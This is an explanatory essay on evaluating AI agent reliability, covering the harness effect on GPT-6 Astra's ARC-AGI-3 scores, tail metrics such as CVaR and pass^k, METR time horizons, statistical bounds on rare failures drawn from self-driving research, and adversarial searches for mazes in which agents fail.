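In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, for the same 55 private games and under the same scoring rule. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference was in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down, so Astra has to redo any reasoning it didn't record. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long (compaction).

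The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, because ARC Prize tested six levels and quoted the best result for each harness. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so nearly all of the gap remains when the effort is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

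OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's higher scores to retained reasoning and compaction. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost.

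People still mix up adapter and Standard scores even when both are reported. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% adapter score against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% Standard score. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its launch coverage.

Scores have risen since. In a November copy of ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, GPT-6.2 has 100.00%. The table doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. For newer scores with the Standard harness, the only source is a news report from December, by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so the middle column below is less certain, apart from the first row:

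| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's results table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

If Faisal's figures are right, which model scores best depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness and about 2 points behind in the results table. Scores this close to 100% can't separate the models much further, because each game's score is capped.

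Neither harness puts a model in the same position as the human players. The adapter is closer in the respect that matters most here, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. The Standard harness takes away that memory, though it lets the model keep written notes, which the players could not do. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because the conditions are identical, but when a model is compared with people, its Standard score probably understates what it can do.

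The level-by-level comparison is the strongest evidence that Astra matches people. ARC Prize reports that, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, so the comparison is with the typical successful player. Action counts don't measure cost, however. The run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

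## Reporting the worst episodes and repeated failures

An evaluator who has already run a set of episodes can describe the agent's bad results at no extra cost. Suppose a person and an agent each attempt ten mazes, with a score out of 100 for each maze. Sorted from worst to best, their scores are:

- Person: 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 95
- Agent: 5, 35, 80, 85, 90, 95, 95, 100, 100, 100

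The averages are equal, but the other summaries differ:

| Summary | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Minimum | 60 | 5 |
| 20th percentile (second-lowest score) | 65 | 35 |
| CVaR at 20% | 62.5 | 20 |
| Share of episodes scoring at least 50 | 100% | 80% |
| Share of episodes scoring at least 80 | 60% | 80% |

The share above a threshold can favour either of them depending on the threshold, so the evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the results, based on what counts as acceptable for the task. A low percentile doesn't reflect how bad the scores below it are. If the agent's worst score fell from 5 to 0, its 20th percentile would still be 35.

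CVaR takes those scores into account. Let α be the chosen fraction, n the number of episodes, and s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ the sorted scores. If m = αn is a whole number,

CVaR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/m.

At 20%, the agent's CVaR is (5 + 35)/2, or 20. At 25%, the tail contains two and a half episodes, so the third-lowest score counts for half: (5 + 35 + 0.5 × 80)/2.5 = 32. The general definition covers both cases:

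CVaR = the largest value, over all t, of t − E[max(t − S, 0)]/α.

The best t is the percentile at α. For the agent at 20%, t is 35. Only one score is lower, by 30 points, so the average shortfall over ten episodes is 3, and 35 − 3/0.2 is again 20. In a small sample, choosing the t that gives the highest value for that sample makes the estimated CVaR too high on average, so the agent looks better than it is.

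When episodes score only 1 or 0, CVaR adds no information beyond the failure probability p. It equals 1 − p/α if p is below α, and 0 otherwise.

### The minimum depends on the number of episodes

Suppose an agent scores 90 in 98% of episodes, 20 in 1.9% and 0 in the remaining 0.1%. The lowest score in a test depends heavily on how long the test is:

| Episodes | Chance that the lowest score is 90 | Chance that it is 20 | Chance that it is 0 |
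|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 13% | 77% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 37% | 63% |

The agent is the same in every row, but it looks worse when tested on more episodes. This matters for comparisons with people, who usually play far fewer. If people played 300 episodes and the agent played 10,000, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 300 of the agent's episodes at random and find the typical minimum.

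The observed minimum can also overestimate or underestimate worst-case performance, W(A), which is the expected score in the least favourable maze. It is too high if the test missed that maze, and too low if the worst episode was a lapse in a maze that the player normally solves. A person who has a 5% chance of failing in any given maze has a W(A) of 0.95, but will almost certainly have a minimum of 0 after a hundred episodes.

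Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, reported several of these summaries for computer-using agents. Their agents had to download records from a simulated trade database that returned errors and duplicates, clean the records and submit them. A score of 1 meant exactly the right records. Each model did five tasks under ten random seeds, which are numbers that fix the environment's random choices, so it had 50 runs in total. Two of the older models had nearly equal means:

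| Summary | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Share of runs clearing 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 did very well more often, but Haiku had no disastrous run. The evidence for a difference in the tail is weak, though, because a single run could account for the whole gap in CVaR. GPT-5's CVaR comes from its ten worst runs, whose scores add up to 7.2. If only one of them was a 0, the other nine averaged 0.80, the same as Haiku's CVaR.

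Zhang and colleagues call the minimum an estimate of the "deployment floor". Fifty runs are too few to justify that description, since a failure that occurs once in 100 runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing. Other methods are needed to work out what a test with no failures can rule out, or to search for failures deliberately.

Their follow-up on GPT-4o was more useful than the minimum score because it identified a fault that a developer can fix. The model sometimes scored 1 and sometimes 0 on the task of removing duplicates, so they ran that task 30 times. GPT-4o tended to request page 0 of the records. It tried a different page number in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures.

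### Lap times leave out the crashes

Average times omit crashes, because an agent that crashes never gets a time. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone, Swift, and three human champions. Swift learned to fly mostly in simulation and used only its onboard sensors and computer. The track was 75 metres long with seven gates, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift.

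Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. In total, it won 15 of 25 races, or 60%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 77% if the races were independent. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second, and its lap times were faster on average and varied less than the pilots'.

In its ten losses, Swift collided with its opponent four times, hit a gate four times, and was slower twice. It therefore lost about a third of all its races through collisions. In the lap-time data, Swift had 483 timed laps but only 115 sequences of three consecutive laps, so at least 138 laps were not part of any such sequence. Some of those flights may have ended in crashes, while others may have been short tests.

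Human pilots could carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, and the champions were good at this. Swift had never learned to recover, because its training episodes ended whenever it hit a gate. The pilots also slowed down when they had a clear lead, so some of the variance in their lap times came from deliberately avoiding crashes. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind.

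The list of causes covers only Swift's losses, so it doesn't show whether Swift crashed more often than the pilots. To find out, an evaluator would have to count every start by both sides, including races that nobody finished. Percentiles can include unfinished races if each one ranks below every finished race. Computing CVaR requires a numerical value for a crash, such as the time limit, and the result depends on the value chosen.

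### Solving the same task every time

For a customer-service agent, one success on a refund request is not enough if the next customer with the same request gets a different answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at one task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If q(x) is the agent's success rate on task x, then

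pass^k = E[q(X)ᵏ].

To estimate the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, the evaluator runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 2, both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.54. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 0.56, but that method overestimates the probability on average.

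The same success rate can produce very different values of pass^k. All three agents below succeed in 90% of attempts. The last column shows pass@k, an older measure that requires only one success in k attempts:

| Agent | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 81% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and solves the rest half the time | 85% | 80% | 99.9% |
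| Always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For an average success rate a, pass^k is between aᵏ and a. It is close to a when failures are concentrated in particular tasks, and close to aᵏ when they are spread evenly across tasks.

In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model and can change records in a shop's or airline's database. An attempt succeeds if the final database is correct and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. The task stays the same between attempts, but the simulated customer may word things differently. In 2024, OpenAI's gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts on the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly saw this drop as a sign of inconsistency. However, if gpt-4o had been 61% likely to succeed on every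 task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must also have been solving some tasks nearly every time.

Pass^8 measures how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at the same task, not its chance of serving eight different customers without an error. If the eight customers' requests are independent draws from the test distribution, that chance is 43% for all three agents in the table. The agent with the highest pass^8 scores higher because it fails the same kind of customer every time.

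Repeated attempts also let the evaluator average the attempts at each task and then calculate CVaR over tasks instead of episodes. This would distinguish the person who has a 5% chance of failing any maze from the agent that always fails the same 5% of mazes. In their worst 5% of mazes, the person's true average is 0.95 and the agent's is 0. But with only two attempts per maze, the person's estimate would be about 0.48, because the mazes that look worst are mostly those where the person was unlucky. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using the first attempts to pick the worst mazes and new attempts to score them.

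It is harder to measure pass^k for people than for agents because people remember the task from earlier attempts. If different people each attempt it once, the differences between them look like inconsistency.

### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues applied a wider set of measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on the GAIA benchmark's validation set, whose 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and on airline tasks from τ-bench. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. A good agent will fail a task every time if the answer key is wrong, so it is worth checking the task before calling a repeated failure systematic.

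They ran every task five times and calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | how much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
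| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Overall reliability, an equal-weighted average of the first three groups, improved only slightly over 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Their confidence matched their success rates more closely over time, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

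The overall score rose only a little partly because of how it is calculated, so the separate metrics are better evidence than the overall trend. Outcome consistency is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails. A model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on that task, even though it has improved. This may be one reason smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. But outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Robustness to tool failures and to changed formats makes up another two ninths, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so those scores had little room to rise.

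To stop averaging from hiding rare but severe violations, the researchers report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. This is still an average. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. To tell them apart, a report has to count violations at each level of severity. The researchers did this for τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

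The study covers two benchmarks with one harness for each, and another harness could produce a different pattern. A language model judged the safety violations, so its errors affect the results. Where possible, the researchers turned off random sampling in the models' outputs, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Using five runs per task also makes outcome consistency look slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task should score 0, but would average 0.2. The study compares models with each other and not with people, so it doesn't show whether people would be more consistent on these tasks.

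Improving capability could solve much of the consistency problem on a fixed set of tasks. An agent with 99% average accuracy must have a pass^8 of at least 92%, and one with 99.9% accuracy must have a pass^8 above 99%. This supports the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and that harder benchmarks will keep agents away from that limit. Their reply understates how much capability helps with repeated success, but high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle reworded instructions outside the test. Even a 0.1% failure rate is too high if the failures include deleting a customer's records.

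### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Reliability also depends on how hard the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert, regardless of how long it takes the agent. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed four times in five.

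The current version uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. An agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

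horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%, according to a March analysis by METR (2026). For both models, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of about 11.

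The two pairs are not strictly comparable. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, although the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March, it corrected a mistake in the fitting method that had made every curve too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's headline figure, its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes, so the curve fitted to its results has to be shallow. A shallow curve also declines slowly on long tasks, which pushes the 50% horizon up. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fall by up to 35%, and their 80% horizons rise by up to 100%.

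The horizon doesn't show whether failures are systematic either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task, it would have solved only 0.4% of them eight times in a row.

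A time horizon also does not measure human parity. The human times come from skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but METR averages only their successful attempts. Many experts may therefore fail a task with a listed time of two hours. To compare reliability, we would need a second curve showing how often people succeed at tasks of each length. Horizons vary a great deal between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data.

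In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons at high reliability are also hard to measure. The curve that fits Opus 4.5's two horizons would put its 90% horizon at about 7 minutes and its 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. The 99% figure means little, because the curve fits poorly on very short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for any model. It expects the 99% trend to resemble those at 50% and 80%, but measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could easily distort the result.

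## How many ordinary test episodes a rare failure requires

A test can easily miss a rare failure, so a perfect result is compatible with a range of failure probabilities. The evaluator can calculate the upper limit of that range.

### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose an agent completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its failure probability is p, each episode succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

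(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that an agent with p = 1 in 10,000 has no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | almost 0% |

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an overview of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

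The bound means that an agent with p above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

Good agents often fail such a test too. An agent that fails once in 2,000 episodes fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. After one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 4,700 episodes to support the same limit. The evaluator should decide how many failures to allow before starting, because extending the test after every failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

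### Estimating a rate and comparing it with a human rate

Estimating a failure rate, unlike putting an upper bound on it, requires observing failures. The number of failures in a long test has a standard deviation of about the square root of its expected value, so with x failures the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, observing that many takes about 96,000 episodes, 32 times the 3,000 needed for the upper bound.

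It takes even more episodes to show that an agent fails slightly less often than people. Suppose people fail once in 1,000 episodes and the agent fails 20% less often. In 3,000 episodes, we would expect 3 failures at the human rate and 2.4 at the agent's, a difference too small to detect. In 124,000 episodes, we would expect 124 and 99. The agent's count typically varies by about 10, so a gap of 25 is usually large enough to detect.

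If h is the human rate and a is the agent's true rate, the approximate number of episodes is

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − a))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the agent better to about 5%, and the 0.842 gives a truly better agent an 80% chance of passing. Halving the gap between a and h roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.

### The RAND calculation for driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied these formulas to self-driving cars at RAND, an American research organisation. They treated each mile as an episode. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. With 95% confidence, the required distances are:

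| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without any failures, that the rate is no higher than the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that cars with a 20% lower rate are safer than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

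A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 518 years to drive the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, but the cars would already be in wide use by then.

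These figures follow from the stated rates and formulas, but some need qualification. Kalra and Paddock say the last row of the table shows that the cars are 20% better, but passing the test shows only that they are better than people by some unknown amount. They also give 5 billion miles for the same comparison, but at that distance a fleet that is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. The figure of 11 billion miles is slightly too low, because about 6% of fleets that are no safer than people would pass under the formula. Keeping that error to 5% takes between 13 and 14 billion miles.

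The formula is much less accurate for large improvements, because it assumes more than about 30 failures. For cars that are 90% safer, it gives 70 million miles, which must be too low because even a test with no deaths takes 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles with at most one death allowed. This strengthens Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically prove its safety before release, since the fleet would need 20 years to drive 435 million miles.

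The human rate is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so it could change again during a long test. Their adjustment for unreported crashes also looks inconsistent. They raise the crash rate from 190 to 382, but they cite a study suggesting that 60% of crashes go unreported, which would make the rate 475. The table does not use the adjusted rate.

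An evaluator might need fewer miles if there is already good evidence that the car is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assumed 90% confidence before road testing that a car was 100 times safer than people. They then used the least favourable beliefs consistent with that assumption, in which the car is either exactly 100 times safer than people or slightly less safe. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 69 million miles without a death. If the initial confidence is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles.

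The 69 million figure therefore depends on strong evidence from outside road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from verifying simple backup systems, such as one that stops the car safely. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify 90% confidence in a death rate of about one in 10 billion miles.

### Human reliability per decision

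*Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the road death rate to argue that people are far more reliable than learned systems. It starts from one death per 100 million miles and assumes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal failure per 10 billion decisions. (The post's percentage, 99.999999999%, has one nine too many.) Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached about 99.997% reliability with its text-generation models, or one failure in about 33,000. People therefore appear to be more than 100,000 times as reliable.

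The size of that gap depends on how many decisions we count. A program that chooses an action ten times a second makes 1,200 decisions per mile at 30 miles per hour. With the same death rate per mile as the human driver, it would have one fatal failure per 120 billion decisions, so it would appear 12 times as reliable without being any safer.

Most driving decisions also can't cause a death because, as one commenter objected, drivers can easily correct most wrong decisions with another. If a mistake would be fatal in one decision every 3,000 miles, one death per 100 million miles means one failure in about 33,000 such decisions, which is also the failure rate of Redwood's models. The death rate alone therefore can't establish the gap in reliability between people and the models. The example doesn't show that they are equally reliable either, because nobody has measured how often such decisions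 arise.

The same death rate is also compatible with frequent mistakes. If drivers made an error every ten miles, such as drifting out of lane or noticing a cyclist late, they would make 10 million errors in 100 million miles. The RAND figures imply about 190 reported crashes and one death over that distance. Drivers would be wrong in one decision out of every 1,000, not one in 10 billion, and their corrections, other drivers' reactions, and the design of roads and cars would prevent nearly all the harm. Much of the fall in the death rate between 1994 and 2013 came from better vehicle design, which the per-decision calculation would count as better human decisions.

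The author calls the numbers rough estimates but is confident that people would be many orders of magnitude ahead however the calculation was done. The examples above don't support that confidence. The author also calls the result "worst-case reliability", but a death rate over all drivers and roads is an average failure probability.

The post's point about tests is stronger, because MNIST, a standard test of handwriting recognition, has 10,000 images, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300 on the error rate. Counting decisions instead of miles would not shorten road testing. At 100 decisions per mile, 275 million miles contain 27.5 billion decisions, so the bound per decision is a hundredth of the bound per mile, but the bound on deaths per mile stays the same.

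### When the bound fails

The 3/n bound assumes that the episodes are independent, the agent stays the same, the test distribution matches real use, and the evaluator notices every failure. An agent can have a perfect record even when one of these assumptions is false.

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 episodes by giving an agent 100 attempts at each of 30 mazes. If the agent either always solves a given maze or never does, repeated attempts add no information. Even if all 3,000 episodes succeed, the evaluator can conclude only that the agent fails in fewer than about 10% of mazes. Drawing a new maze for each episode would lower that bound to about 0.1%.

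Episodes can also affect each other if the agent carries something over, such as a full memory or a bad note to itself. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes independence as a reasonable assumption when uses are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between uses. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), wrongly assuming independence sometimes has almost no effect and sometimes makes reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

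Software updates break the second assumption. If a developer tests ten successive versions for 300 episodes each and sees no failures, the total is 3,000 episodes, but the current version has completed only 300. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 1 in 100. If the latest update had introduced a fault, the evaluator would still see no failures until a situation triggered it.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, estimated that testing a car against a target of one death per billion hours would take 30 billion miles of driving. That is only the average distance between deaths at the target rate, so a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of passing the test without a death. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target would take about 90 billion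 miles without a death. They also argued that changing a single line of the car's planning code means starting the test again, and they proposed a formal safety model as an alternative to counting miles.

If a change leaves most of the car's behaviour the same, restarting the test from zero would waste evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence an evaluator can keep. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles from their earlier example without a death. If the evaluator is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The calculation assumes 90% confidence in the old version's design, but it counts evidence for the new design only through the comparison with the old one. An evaluator with equally good evidence for the new design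 would do better to assess it directly.

The third assumption fails when difficult situations are more common in use than in the test. Suppose an agent always fails in mazes with a locked door, which make up 1 in 10,000 test mazes but 1 in 100 mazes in use. The agent has a 74% chance of passing a 3,000-episode test without a failure, but would fail about once in every 100 uses. The evaluator could discover this beforehand by comparing how often locked doors appear in the test and in records of use, but only if they thought to check for locked doors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar complaint about testing self-driving cars on easy, empty roads.

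Evidence from one set of conditions counts for less in another, even when the new conditions seem easier. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) gave the example of a car that had driven safely in winter and would now drive in the same city in summer. Dangerous situations made up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, and they assumed 90% confidence that summer was no worse. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones.

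The bound also assumes that the scoring program catches every failure. If it catches only a quarter of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 12/n, and 3,000 episodes with no recorded failures rule out only rates above 1 in 250. A clean record doesn't show whether the program missed any failures. One way to check is to insert known failures into the logs and count how many it catches.

Some failures are hard to identify even with complete logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that can override a car's planned action. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. The evaluator has to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, and the result depends on how well the simulation predicts other drivers. Salako and Muhammad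 also found that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the evaluator tries to use them cautiously.

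## Searching for situations in which the agent fails

If an agent always fails in mazes that come up once in 10,000, a random test of 3,000 mazes will probably miss them. An evaluator can instead search for these failures by changing mazes in ways that make the agent do worse. Researchers have used such adversarial searches to find serious failures in agents that match people on average, and even in Go programs far stronger than any human player.

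### How the search works

The evaluator first fixes the set of allowed situations, or the search will soon produce goals that nobody can reach. For mazes, the rules might require a fixed grid, one goal, and an open route short enough to walk within the time limit. A simple search then has five steps:

1. Generate some random mazes, run the agent several times in each, and pick the maze with the lowest average score.
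2. Make copies of that maze with one small change each, such as an extra wall, a missing wall or a moved goal. Discard any copy that breaks the rules.
3. Run the agent several times in each copy, and keep the worst copy if its average is lower than the current maze's. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops falling.
4. Simplify the maze by taking out anything the failure doesn't depend on.
5. Run the agent again in the final maze, and use only these new runs to estimate how often it fails there.

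With 20 copies per round, five runs per copy and 50 rounds, steps 2 and 3 take 5,000 episodes. The search can get stuck in a maze where every small change helps the agent, so it helps to restart from several different mazes.

The search works better when the score shows how close the agent came to failing. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent fails only in a few isolated mazes, nearly every changed copy scores 1. The evaluator then cannot tell which changes lead towards a failure, and the search does no better than random testing. The time taken to reach the goal is more informative. If the agent takes 20 seconds in one maze, 35 in a changed copy and 55 in a changed copy of that, it is getting close to a 60-second limit even though it has succeeded every time.

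Step 5 is necessary because the search selects mazes where the agent happened to fail as well as mazes where it usually fails. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success in every maze. If the evaluator tries 1,000 mazes five times each, the agent will fail at least three times in about nine of them, even though those nine are no harder than the rest. In 20 new runs in one of those mazes, the agent would succeed about 18 times. If it fails all 20, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate in that maze is below 14%.

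Changing one wall at a time is slow when a situation has hundreds of parts. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett, Cobb and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to compress each racetrack into a short list of numbers and rebuild a track from such a list. It then searches over the numbers, with a further step to ensure that every track is valid. A small change to one number can alter the whole track coherently, which is hard to do by moving single pieces of road.

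They compared two ways of choosing the next tracks to try, an evolution strategy and Bayesian optimisation. An evolution strategy runs a batch of tracks, keeps those that best meet the goal of the search and makes slightly altered copies of them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far to pick the most promising track, which usually takes fewer episodes but more calculation per episode. It is therefore better suited to slow simulators or tests with real robots. However, the neural network had learned only from tracks made by an existing generator, so a search through it may never reach a very different kind of track.

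### Simple mazes that agents couldn't solve

Ruderman and colleagues searched for 3D mazes in which DeepMind's navigation agents performed worst. They varied the structure of the mazes, which the agents had to navigate from a first-person view, and found simple layouts in which the agents failed.

Kohli and colleagues illustrate the result with a chart of how many mazes have each failure probability. The agent rarely fails in most mazes, but it fails nearly every time in a small fraction of them, and random sampling almost never produces one of these. This resembles the imaginary agent that never solves 5% of mazes, except that the bad mazes are far rarer here.

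The agent still failed in these mazes after the researchers removed many of the walls. A longer path to the goal can't explain these failures, because removing a wall never blocks an existing route. If the agent had enough time to reach the goal in the original maze, it also had enough time in the simplified one. A simpler maze is also easier for a developer to study, just as a bug is easier to find when a programmer cuts the failing program down to the few lines that cause it.

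Removing walls doesn't always make a maze easier. A large open space has fewer landmarks, and an agent that has learned to follow walls may wander in it. The simplified maze may also be one that the generator would never produce. The evaluator should therefore keep both versions, because the original shows that the failure occurs in an allowed maze and the simplified one helps to explain it.

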